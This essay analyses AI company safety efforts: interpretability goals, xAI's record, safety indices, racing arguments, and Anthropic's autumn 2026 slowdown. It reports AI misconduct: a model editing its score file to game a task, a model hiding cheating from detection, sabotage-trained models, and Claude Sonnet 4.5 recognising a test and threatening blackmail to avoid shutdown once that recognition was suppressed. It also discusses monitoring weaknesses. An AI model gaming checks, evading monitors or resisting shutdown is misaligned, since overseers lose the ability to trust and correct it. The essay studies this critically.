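In the 2025 essay Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "a goal of getting to 'interpretability can reliably detect most model problems' by 2027". Separately, he said he would "bet strongly" that within 5–10 years, so between 2030 and 2035, interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. The goal was more ambitious than the forecast, at least in its date. He feared that AI systems as capable as a "country of geniuses" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, which may be why he wanted a usable detector sooner than he expected a fully developed one.

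Since then Anthropic has found real problems this way. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it instead edited the file containing the score. The Jacobian lens showed the word "manipulation" while the model typed the false figures. In a model that researchers had trained to sabotage code, the lens showed "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of responses to ordinary requests, even where the code looked normal.

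*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces another method, which trains a model to describe its internal states in sentences. A description counts as good if it contains enough information to reconstruct the original state. Anthropic reports that when Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the descriptions showed it considering how to avoid detection. The method also helped find the training data that had made an early version of Opus 4.6 answer some English questions in other languages. But the descriptions can include things that were never in the state.

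These individual successes don't establish the detection rate that "reliably detect most" implies. To estimate that rate, a company could hide known faults in many models, ask a separate team to find them by looking only at the internals, and count the hits and false alarms. Anthropic had tried something like this on a small scale by 2025. One team planted a flaw in a model and several others looked for it. More than one team found it, and some of those made good use of interpretability tools. Even a high score might overstate how well the tools work, because planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise by accident.

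Judged by what happened outside such exercises, Anthropic has not yet reached its goal. Its checks did not predict the break-ins of 2026, and when it later looked inside Mythos 5, it found only weak evidence. If "by 2027" means before 2027 begins, Anthropic has less than a month left and will almost certainly miss the goal. If it means before 2027 ends, the company has about thirteen months.

It is unclear whether the 2027 goal still stands. Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026 that the interpretability team had moved from trying to fully understand how models work to research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The change suits the 2027 goal in one way, because a detector can work without a complete theory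 of what it detects. But it also suggests that neither team expected full understanding soon enough to be useful.

The task has since become harder. Lindsey says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has reported a similar loss of visibility in GPT-6 Astra. So developers are losing an easier way to monitor their models before the replacement is finished.

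### Whether ignorance means danger

Not knowing how a system works removes one possible reason for thinking it safe, but it is not evidence that the system will do harm. Amodei likewise wrote that developers cannot predict harmful behaviour well, and so struggle to rule it out, because they cannot see the models' mechanisms. He added that the same ignorance makes it hard to prove that the danger exists, and he sympathised both with people who found the theoretical arguments for it compelling and with people who found them laughable.

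Medicine is the usual counterexample. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody could explain how it relieved pain until the pharmacologist John Vane did in 1971. Doctors still argue about how general anaesthetics work. With newer drugs, testing makes up for much of the missing understanding. Companies test a drug on animals and then on people, compare those patients with others who did not receive it, and submit the results to a regulator. Doctors keep reporting side effects after the drug goes on sale.

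This last stage matters because trials miss some harms. In the early 1980s researchers linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. By then, millions of people had taken the drug over eighty years. Nobody had predicted the problem from Vane's discovery, so understanding a drug's mechanism doesn't guarantee safety either.

AI is in some ways easier to test than a drug. A developer can run the same model thousands of times, restart it from any point and change one detail at a time, which no doctor can do with a patient. But if a model passes all of n independent tests, the developer can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000, because a model with that failure rate would pass them all about 5% of the time. At that rate, a million uses a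 day would produce about a thousand failures.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in 1957, seemed safe until thousands of babies whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy were born with severe deformities. Its maker had not properly tested it for effects on pregnancy. AI models have far more uses than a sedative, and developers replace them every few months, so testers may miss many more conditions and have less time to discover them.

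Unlike a pill, an AI model can also pick up signs that it is being tested. Drug trials have a similar problem with patients, so researchers give some of them a placebo without saying who got which. Anthropic placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in an invented scenario where it could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down, and it never did. But the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When researchers switched off the patterns linked to the suspicion that a scenario is fake, the model threatened blackmail some of the time.

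This suggests that the good behaviour depended partly on the model recognising a test, though removing parts of its internal activity might also have impaired its judgment in other ways. Passing a safety test is weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise the test, and the researchers needed an interpretability tool to find out that it could. Testing can't fully replace understanding how a model works if some of that understanding is needed to check that the tests are valid.

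Better tools would not settle the matter either. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who is sceptical of many claims about AI, told VentureBeat in response to Amodei's essay that interpretability is valuable but "not a silver bullet", and doubted that it should be the main pillar of alignment. Nanda is optimistic that it can demonstrate misalignment, but warns that "failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). A clean brain scan for AI would be somewhat reassuring, as a clean set of tests is, but either could miss problems that nobody knew to look for.

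How much this ignorance matters depends mostly on what people let the model do. Doctors could learn about aspirin from its failures because each one harmed a single patient and the rest of the world had time to react. The same approach works for a chatbot that gives a wrong answer, but it would not work for a system whose first serious failure was irreversible. The inference from ignorance to danger is strongest for that kind of system. Amodei made a similar distinction in 2025, when he called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how powerful, autonomous systems work. By November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he was treating the ability to look inside a model as one of several things that determine whether people lose control of it, along with careful training and developers' willingness to hold a model back.

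Some customers already apply a version of this rule. Amodei noted in 2025 that many financial and safety-critical businesses did not use AI for their riskiest work, because nobody could put firm limits on its errors.

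## Elon Musk's warnings and a comparison of companies' safety records

The executives who worry most about AI don't always run the most careful companies. Elon Musk is the clearest example. He has warned of an AI catastrophe for more than a decade, yet his company xAI has one of the worst safety ratings in the industry.

Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014. In September 2023 he told senators there was "some chance – above zero – that AI will kill us all", and in October 2024 he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10–20%. All three statements appear in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly rating of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit.

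His estimate has hardly changed since. When an interviewer asked him in July 2026 whether he still saw a 10–20% chance that AI would end humanity, he did not disagree. In September, Senator Ted Cruz said that Musk had given him the same range, according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026). Musk apparently gives a senator the same estimate he gives the public, which is slight evidence that he is sincere. But AI improved enormously between 2024 and 2026, so an estimate that hardly changed probably reflects a general attitude more than a forecast he keeps revising. "Goes bad" could also cover many outcomes besides the end of humanity.

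### The pause letter and the founding of xAI

In March 2023, Musk signed the pause letter organised by the Institute. It called on all AI companies to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly.

Musk had registered a company called X.AI in Nevada on 9 March, thirteen days before the letter came out. He announced xAI publicly in July and released its chatbot, Grok, in November. Critics concluded that he had wanted his rivals to stop while he caught up.

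Musk did not violate the pause called for in the letter he signed, because the first Grok was weaker than GPT-4. But for the same reason, signing required no sacrifice from him. A pause on models more powerful than GPT-4 would have held back OpenAI while leaving a newcomer free to build its first model. Musk may have been sincere, since he had been voicing the same fear for nine years, but his signature is poor evidence of how much he would give up for safety.

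Musk's support for SB 1047, the California safety bill that OpenAI opposed in 2024, is better evidence because the bill would have applied to xAI as well. But the Institute's reviewers found that xAI was silent on most policy questions, and noted a gap between what Musk said and what his company did.

### What xAI has done about safety

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and fifteen other companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which describe the abilities that would make a model dangerous and what the company will do when a model approaches them. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and a fuller version that August. In between, it released Grok 4 without the safety testing report that usually accompanies a major model, and published one about six weeks later.

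The reviewers found some useful thresholds in xAI's framework. But xAI had not said who decides what happens when a model crosses one, or tied the decision to release a model to whether it crosses one, so they called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". They also found "gaping holes" in its published tests, including a lack of data on how well its models can do AI research, an ability relevant to the fear that AI will start to improve itself. They saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI had answered the Institute's questionnaire for earlier editions but not in 2026, so some of the missing evidence may exist inside the company.

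Grok's public failures are easier to verify. In May 2025, its replies to unrelated messages mentioned "white genocide" in South Africa, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. That July, Grok posted praise of Hitler, and xAI apologised. Around the start of 2026, people used it to digitally undress others in photographs, including children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and xAI restricted the image-editing feature. The reviewers gave the company an F for current harms.

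No model escaped human control in any of these cases, so they have little direct bearing on the risk of extinction. But they count against the idea that Musk's fears have made xAI cautious about what it releases. The grade may be somewhat out of date, because the Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. xAI, which had merged with Musk's rocket firm SpaceX by February (Fortune, 2026), released Grok 4.5 in July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, in *AISN #77*).

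### Taking part instead of watching

In the July interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, Musk explained why he builds AI even though he fears it. He predicted that AI might surpass the sum of human intelligence within five years and help bring "amazing abundance" within ten (The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*). He thought it unlikely that people would still be in charge by then.

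A Chinese account of the interview, Zhao Ying's *马斯克最新访谈* ("Musk's latest interview"), gives Musk's reasoning. He said he could not stop AI and robots even if he wanted to, so it was better to be involved and try to influence how they turned out. In his view, people could only make a bad outcome less likely. Beddoes asked whether he would board a rocket with a 10–20% chance of exploding and killing him, and he said yes.

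A passenger on that rocket risks only his own life, but a company that builds dangerous AI also risks the lives of people who never agreed to it. Musk could reply that everyone already faces this risk because others will build AI whatever he does. In that case, his taking part helps only if it makes AI safer, so one would expect xAI to put unusual effort into safety, but its record suggests the opposite.

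Musk has also given a reason unrelated to influence. In July 2025 he said he would want to be around to see advanced AI even if it proved bad for humanity (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). Someone with that motive would join the AI race even without a plan to make it safer.

Musk did propose a safeguard to Beddoes. The leading companies would hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and give one another a week or two of early access to new models. The government would step in only if a company flagged a problem that the developer was not working to fix. Musk said that "competitors can keep each other honest", according to Fortune. Rivals have the skill and the motive to find faults in each other's models. But they also have a motive to go easy on each other if they all want to release quickly, and a company that is behind gains the most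 from early access to the leader's models. Two weeks earlier, Musk had conceded that no company had released a model as good as Anthropic's (Zimmermann, 2026, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*).

Musk now has a financial interest in Anthropic too. In November 2026 he mocked the company for fearing a superintelligence that it might itself create. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, for computing power. Musk would therefore earn a great deal by supplying the project he was ridiculing.

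### Two ways of scoring companies

For its July 2026 index, the Institute gathered public documents, news reports and survey answers about nine companies. It sorted this evidence into 37 indicators in six areas, such as testing, current harms and plans for controlling superhuman AI. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), and chose their own weights for the indicators. The Institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six area scores.

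Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, studied eight promises that sixteen companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. These included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. The researchers turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a point whenever a company's own publications showed that it had done what it promised. Two of them scored every company independently and agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest. Their evidence ends in December 2024.

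The table compares these scores with what five leaders have said. The figure for Amodei comes from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

| Leader and company | Stated concern | Future of Life Institute grade, July 2026 | White House promises kept, from Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, xAI | 10–20% chance that AI "goes bad" | F (0.65) | Did not sign |
| Amodei, Anthropic | 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | C+ (2.66) | 80.0% |
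| Altman, OpenAI | Warned of extinction in 2015 and 2023, later grew more optimistic, warned again in 2026 | C (2.28) | 83.3% |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Wants AI risk treated as seriously as climate change | C (2.01) | 76.7% (all of Google) |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | In 2024 described deception by AI as a "longer-term theoretical" risk | D+ (1.32) | 66.7% |

Ranking the leaders by how worried they sound takes judgment, but one reasonable order, from most to least worried, is Amodei, Musk, Hassabis, Altman, Zuckerberg. The rank correlation between this order and the index grades is 0.3, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders). Shuffling the companies at random would produce a correlation at least that high about a third of the time. Without Musk the correlation rises to 0.8, but with only four companies, chance would still produce one at least that high about one time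 in six.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are each one answer apart in the White House scores (25, 24 and 23 out of 30). These gaps mean almost nothing, because the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the answers.

### Whether any pattern survives

The index could favour companies whose leaders warn the public about catastrophe, because such warnings are one of its indicators. That indicator is one of ten in its area, so if the experts weighted all ten equally, it could change the overall score by at most 4.3 ÷ 10 ÷ 6, or about 0.07 points. A larger worry is that the experts might give higher marks for existential safety to companies that talk about it a lot. Without these two areas, the companies stay in the same order, with average letter grades in the other four of about 2.7 for Anthropic, 2.2 for OpenAI, 2.0 for Google DeepMind, 1.3 for Meta and 0.4 for xAI.

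Both scores depend heavily on what companies document, so a company that tests carefully but publishes nothing would do badly on either. Wang and colleagues gave Meta a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The Institute also uses news reports, but it admits that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

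Testing how models behave would avoid some of these problems. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that rates leading models as they act autonomously. The models differed widely, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, did worst. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports an objection from the French company Mistral, which came last in the index, that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. That may be true, but the tracker's results suggest that open models have safety problems beyond missing documents.

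Axios noted that several of the raters are prominent researchers and advocates who are very worried about advanced AI, and the Institute campaigns on the issue. They may therefore mark the whole industry harshly. They do not seem to favour people who share their fears, though, since Musk gave the Institute $10 million in 2015 and his company still got a failing grade.

It is also unclear whose concern should count. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind but answers to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who said at a 2025 summit that the biggest risk could be missing out. The reviewers found Google "largely uncooperative on policy" despite what Hassabis says in public.

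A wider sample weakens the pattern further. Under Satya Nadella, who had played down fears about AI, Microsoft kept 73.3% of its White House promises, almost as many as Google. Inflection AI and Stability AI, whose leaders signed the extinction statement, kept 36.7% each, although both leaders had left by the time the evidence was complete. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, was a much better guide to a company's record than its leader's statements. The forum's six members averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The members are mostly very large or well-funded firms, which can afford to hire people to write safety reports.

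Even a strong correlation between executives' concern and good safety scores wouldn't prove that concern makes companies careful. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose, so his concern and its safety work may both follow from that choice. Putting a concerned executive in charge of Mistral might therefore improve its score by much less than the correlation implies.

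Comparing a company's grades over time avoids part of this problem. Meta reorganised its AI leadership in 2025, and its new chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, had earlier warned that superintelligence could help people make bioweapons. Meta's grade then rose from D to D+ between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, but new laws in California and Europe were also pushing companies to publish fuller safety frameworks. xAI fell from D to F over the same period, though Musk sounded just as worried as before.

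The remaining pattern is weak and lopsided. In the index, no company whose leader mostly dismisses extreme risks scores above a D+, and the leaders of the three highest-scoring companies all acknowledge those risks. Microsoft's White House score is a reason not to read too much into even this pattern. As xAI shows, a leader's worry doesn't necessarily mean that his company is careful.

### The argument for racing out of caution

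Musk's explanation is a loose version of an argument that many people in AI companies accept. It begins with the assumption that somebody will build very powerful AI soon, whatever any one company does. Whoever leads will make the most important decisions about safety, and a company can lead, or influence those who do, only if it has frontier models itself. A careful company should therefore race, to keep worse companies from building very powerful AI first.

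Some invented figures illustrate the argument. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if a careful company wins the race and 30% if a reckless one does. If only reckless companies are competing, the risk is 30%. If a careful company enters and has a 40% chance of winning, the risk falls to 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30%, or 22%.

But another competitor makes everyone hurry. If the extra haste adds 5 percentage points to the risk, whoever wins, the total is 27% and entering is still worthwhile. If it adds 10 points, the total is 32% and the careful company makes things worse by entering. Entry breaks even at 8 points, the chance of winning multiplied by the difference between the two companies' risks.

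An executive can therefore speed up as he becomes more concerned. Suppose he comes to think AI is twice as dangerous, with risks of 20% and 60%. The benefit of entering doubles to 16 points, so he has more reason to race than before, unless he also thinks haste has become twice as harmful.

The argument is weakest in assuming that the company is more careful than its rivals. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI so that Google would not be first, Amodei left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, and Musk then started xAI. Each new company added a competitor, and at most one of them can be the most careful. If a founder is wrong about being safer than the others, his company brings no benefit to offset the haste. By August 2026 Musk was arguing that his company needed to build powerful AI before others did. In *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, Landymore (2026)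 could not make sense of his reason.

The safety scores are rough but useful here because they are an attempt to measure the difference the argument depends on. Anthropic's lead of 0.38 points over OpenAI modestly supports its version of the argument. xAI scores far below the three companies that Musk might claim to be keeping in check, so on this evidence the argument does not justify xAI's place in the race.

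A careful company also has to use its lead at some point to test for longer or hold a model back. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A company can defend this with the same argument that brought it into the race, that stopping alone would hand the lead to someone worse. But that argument applies at every level of danger, so a company that accepts it without limit will never have a reason to stop first. An executive who says he is racing out of caution should therefore be able to say in advance how large a lead, or how serious a warning sign, would make his company slow down.

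## Anthropic's call to slow down in autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking the AI industry to slow down. By early December Anthropic had given outside evaluators desks in its offices and postponed its next model. It had also launched new models and sold shares to the public. The autumn is a good test of follow-through because Anthropic could keep some of Amodei's promises on its own, while others depended on rivals and governments.

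Anthropic had already raised the idea in June, when it wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Anthropic promised to study how a pause might work but did not offer to slow its own work. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said he didn't think the call was genuine and that Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments should set the rules, not private companies acting alone.

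### What employees said

The bluntest admissions that autumn came from staff. By 9 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, had resigned from Anthropic and accused the frontier companies of "gambling with our lives". *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios.

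Evan Hubinger, the senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

Hubinger's percentage is only a forecast, but whether Anthropic has a plan is a fact about the company today, and few people are better placed to know it. Anthropic does have a research programme, so he presumably meant that it had no plan he would expect to succeed. That is still a judgement, but he bases it on daily contact with the work.

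Axios reported that many people saw his post as either a public relations blunder or deliberate fear marketing ahead of the share offering. The marketing theory fits Coxon badly, since he had quit and was attacking his former employer. It fits Hubinger a little better because he stayed. But a company trying to impress investors would probably not tell them it had no plan for controlling its future products.

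Paul Christiano, whose 2023 estimates of AI risk many people still quote, joined OpenAI's board and safety committee the same week. He expected humanity to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence unless alignment methods became more robust before anyone built it. As a new director, he had some responsibility for the company, but he was not speaking as its chief executive.

Amodei sounds much more hopeful than Hubinger. In November he wrote that the right choices could make the risks of AI "very small". The two views are compatible if Hubinger doubts that people will make those choices. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of extinction is 1% if companies and governments choose well and 30% if they don't. Someone who sees a two-in-three chance that they will choose well should put the overall risk at about 11%. An executive who quotes only the 1% would be telling the truth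 as he sees it, but his listeners would be far less worried than Hubinger's.

### Amodei's reasons and his three steps

Amodei wrote that two things had convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. He feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace developers' ability to understand and control their systems. The second was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July. He worried that within 6–12 months, a more capable swarm that was just as misaligned could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

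The botnet forecast is more precise than most executives' warnings, since it covers March to September 2027. But Amodei wrote only that a swarm could be capable of this by then, so his forecast could be right even if no swarm does it.

His claim about faster progress has some outside support. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. That autumn, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

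Amodei proposed three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives an outside team ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that it can check safety practices, report incidents and help assess how the company trains its models. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever others did.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This needs rivals to take part, and some forms of it need government support because they are legally difficult.
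3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Evaluators can tell the public whether a company is keeping its word, but they do not slow it down. Amodei was therefore asking the industry to slow down, while the only one of his steps that Anthropic took alone would not slow development. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) noted that Anthropic had already reported slowing some reinforcement learning after the summer's incidents, but that slowdown was a response to particular failures.

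Amodei had previously opposed a pause, and he explained why he had changed his mind. In 2023, he wrote, models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can now see what goes wrong by studying current models. He thought even an extra year or two, used well by researchers, could greatly reduce the risk. That is a coherent reason to call for a slowdown in 2026 and not in 2023, and it commits him to showing how Anthropic uses any time it gains.

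Anthropic may also have had a competitive motive. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and businesses adopted it quickly. A company that is losing ground benefits when everyone slows down. But Anthropic had raised the idea in June, before Astra came out, so competition cannot be the whole explanation.

### How other chief executives responded

The day after the essay appeared, CBS broadcast an interview with Amodei. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes him as saying that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks. The accusation is more serious than a warning about the future, because lying means saying something one believes to be false. If he is right, some executives' reassurances were worth nothing as evidence. But an accusation against a whole industry is hard to check, and names and dates would have given reporters something to investigate.

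Altman answered the essay the day it came out. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces his post, in which he wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He added that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI followed through in November and let four outside organisations begin their assessments. In June it had insisted that governments should make the rules, so accepting outside evaluators without waiting for a law was a real change.

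Altman had been having similar thoughts before he read the essay. On 11 September he told Alyson Shontell, Fortune's editor-in-chief, that no gamble with humanity was acceptable, and that he would have no problem defying his investors if OpenAI needed to pause or stop. He also alluded to a pact with other companies to slow down until safety work could catch up (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*).

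Taken literally, Altman's first remark would rule out building any AI with a known risk of extinction, however small. He probably meant something looser, such as that the risk had to be low enough to be worth taking, in which case the important question is how low. His remark about investors is a promise about a situation that has not arisen. He gave one piece of evidence that people can check when he called a share offering "ill-timed" given the safety concerns and said OpenAI would not hold one before 2027. Anthropic went ahead with its own in November. Postponing an offering may be a sacrifice, but companies also do it for ordinary financial reasons.

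Musk also supported the essay, according to 凤凰网's *消息称Anthropic拟于IPO前推出新AI模型，应对GPT-6 Astra竞争压力* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters story about Anthropic's plans. He gave up nothing by endorsing it, and two months later he was mocking Anthropic's fears.

### The evaluators and what they found

Anthropic began to keep its promise on evaluators within a week. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, and both companies expected to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. On 15 October it said it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

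Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. Anthropic can still require METR to remove some sensitive findings. A company has good reasons for such a rule, since a report on how a model could help make a weapon might itself help someone make one, but the company could also use the rule to hide embarrassing findings. METR's November review partly addressed this risk. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to say whether it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing parts.

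Accenture is a less obvious choice. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. But Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so bad news about AI safety could hurt its sales. Anthropic conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay them.

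METR had meanwhile finished a more limited review of the claim behind the debate, that Anthropic's models were safe enough for the time being. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in August. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating by arguing that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that the company was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thought its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

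METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The reviewers gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that the report's methods would detect a higher level of risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

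This supports Amodei's call for a slowdown better than Anthropic's safety record. If the models are safe mainly because they are weak, each gain in capability removes some of that protection, and the safeguards have to improve in time to replace it. The review doesn't show whether Hubinger's 10% estimate is right, because it covers models that existed in July and his estimate covers the next ten years.

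METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described the exercise as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication under the older terms that applied, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. Anthropic deserves some credit for candour for letting a critical review be published.

Cotra, who studies AI risk, thinks people are putting too much faith in evaluators too early. An auditor needs a definite claim to check, and AI companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. Even good results on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Giving METR's staff access keeps companies from withholding evidence, but nobody yet knows how to make some of the measurements the staff would need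 to report.

### New models and a delayed one

On 19 September, a week after the essay, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) cited three unnamed sources who said Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum. Anthropic might have been worried because Astra accounted for about 13% of business spending on AI and Claude Fable, its own model, for about 8%, according to figures from the expense-management company Ramp reported by 凤凰网. Anthropic declined to comment, but a person familiar with the discussions said the company was still assessing the new model's safety.

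The story is weak evidence of hypocrisy, because a company can consider a release without rushing it. Anthropic did keep launching models. It published a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, for Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and in November it published *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, about what is now its strongest public model. These launches didn't break a promise, because Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. But he had also written that companies must slow how fast they improve their models, and continued launches do not show whether Anthropic was doing that. To find out, an outsider would have to compare how much its models improved per month before and after September.

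Amodei announced more definite steps on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic moved pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if its security and alignment work was not ready. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse, and some launches had slipped. It had moved dozens of technical staff from building more capable models to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were following.

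Amodei also announced that whenever Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research on making later models more capable. He called this an experiment and said the waiting period might get longer.

| Step | Who had to act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Started; METR has six people inside and can publish without a veto |
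| Limits agreed among democracies | Rival companies and governments | No binding limit; Amodei was asking Congress for one |
| Global coordination | Governments | The White House had taken steps towards an incident hotline with China |
| Later start for the next model | Anthropic | Announced; outsiders can begin to judge it in January |
| 14-day wait before using new models in research | Anthropic | Announced as an experiment |
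| Pause in general releases | Anthropic | Some launches delayed, by Amodei's account |
| Staff moved to safety work | Anthropic | Dozens moved, more than 100 moving |

Most of what the public knows about the last four rows comes from Anthropic. METR's team may be able to confirm them, since it can see much of what employees see. The value of the pause in releases depends on which models Anthropic held back and for how long. Staff numbers can be misleading because a researcher may do similar work under a new job title. However, the people moved included several of the company's most senior leaders in capabilities research, who would be hard to spare.

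### How much time the delays buy

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies. That is a fair description of how far the delay might set Anthropic back, but it doesn't measure how much the delay helps everyone else.

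In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model of AI progress to make the following estimates of how far each measure would push back future milestones.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI accelerates | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
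| 60–90-day wait, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months later | About 3.5–5 months later |

Lifland expects the six-week delay to pretraining to postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2–3 days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic continues its other research during the delay. The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies each time the company trains a better model, so the delays add up.

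These figures are medians from very wide ranges, and no one has seen AI research become fully automated, so they could be far off. The comparison between the measures is probably more reliable. It suggests that the announcement that attracted the most attention may slow AI the least. A sacrifice can be good evidence that an executive is sincere even if it hardly affects the danger.

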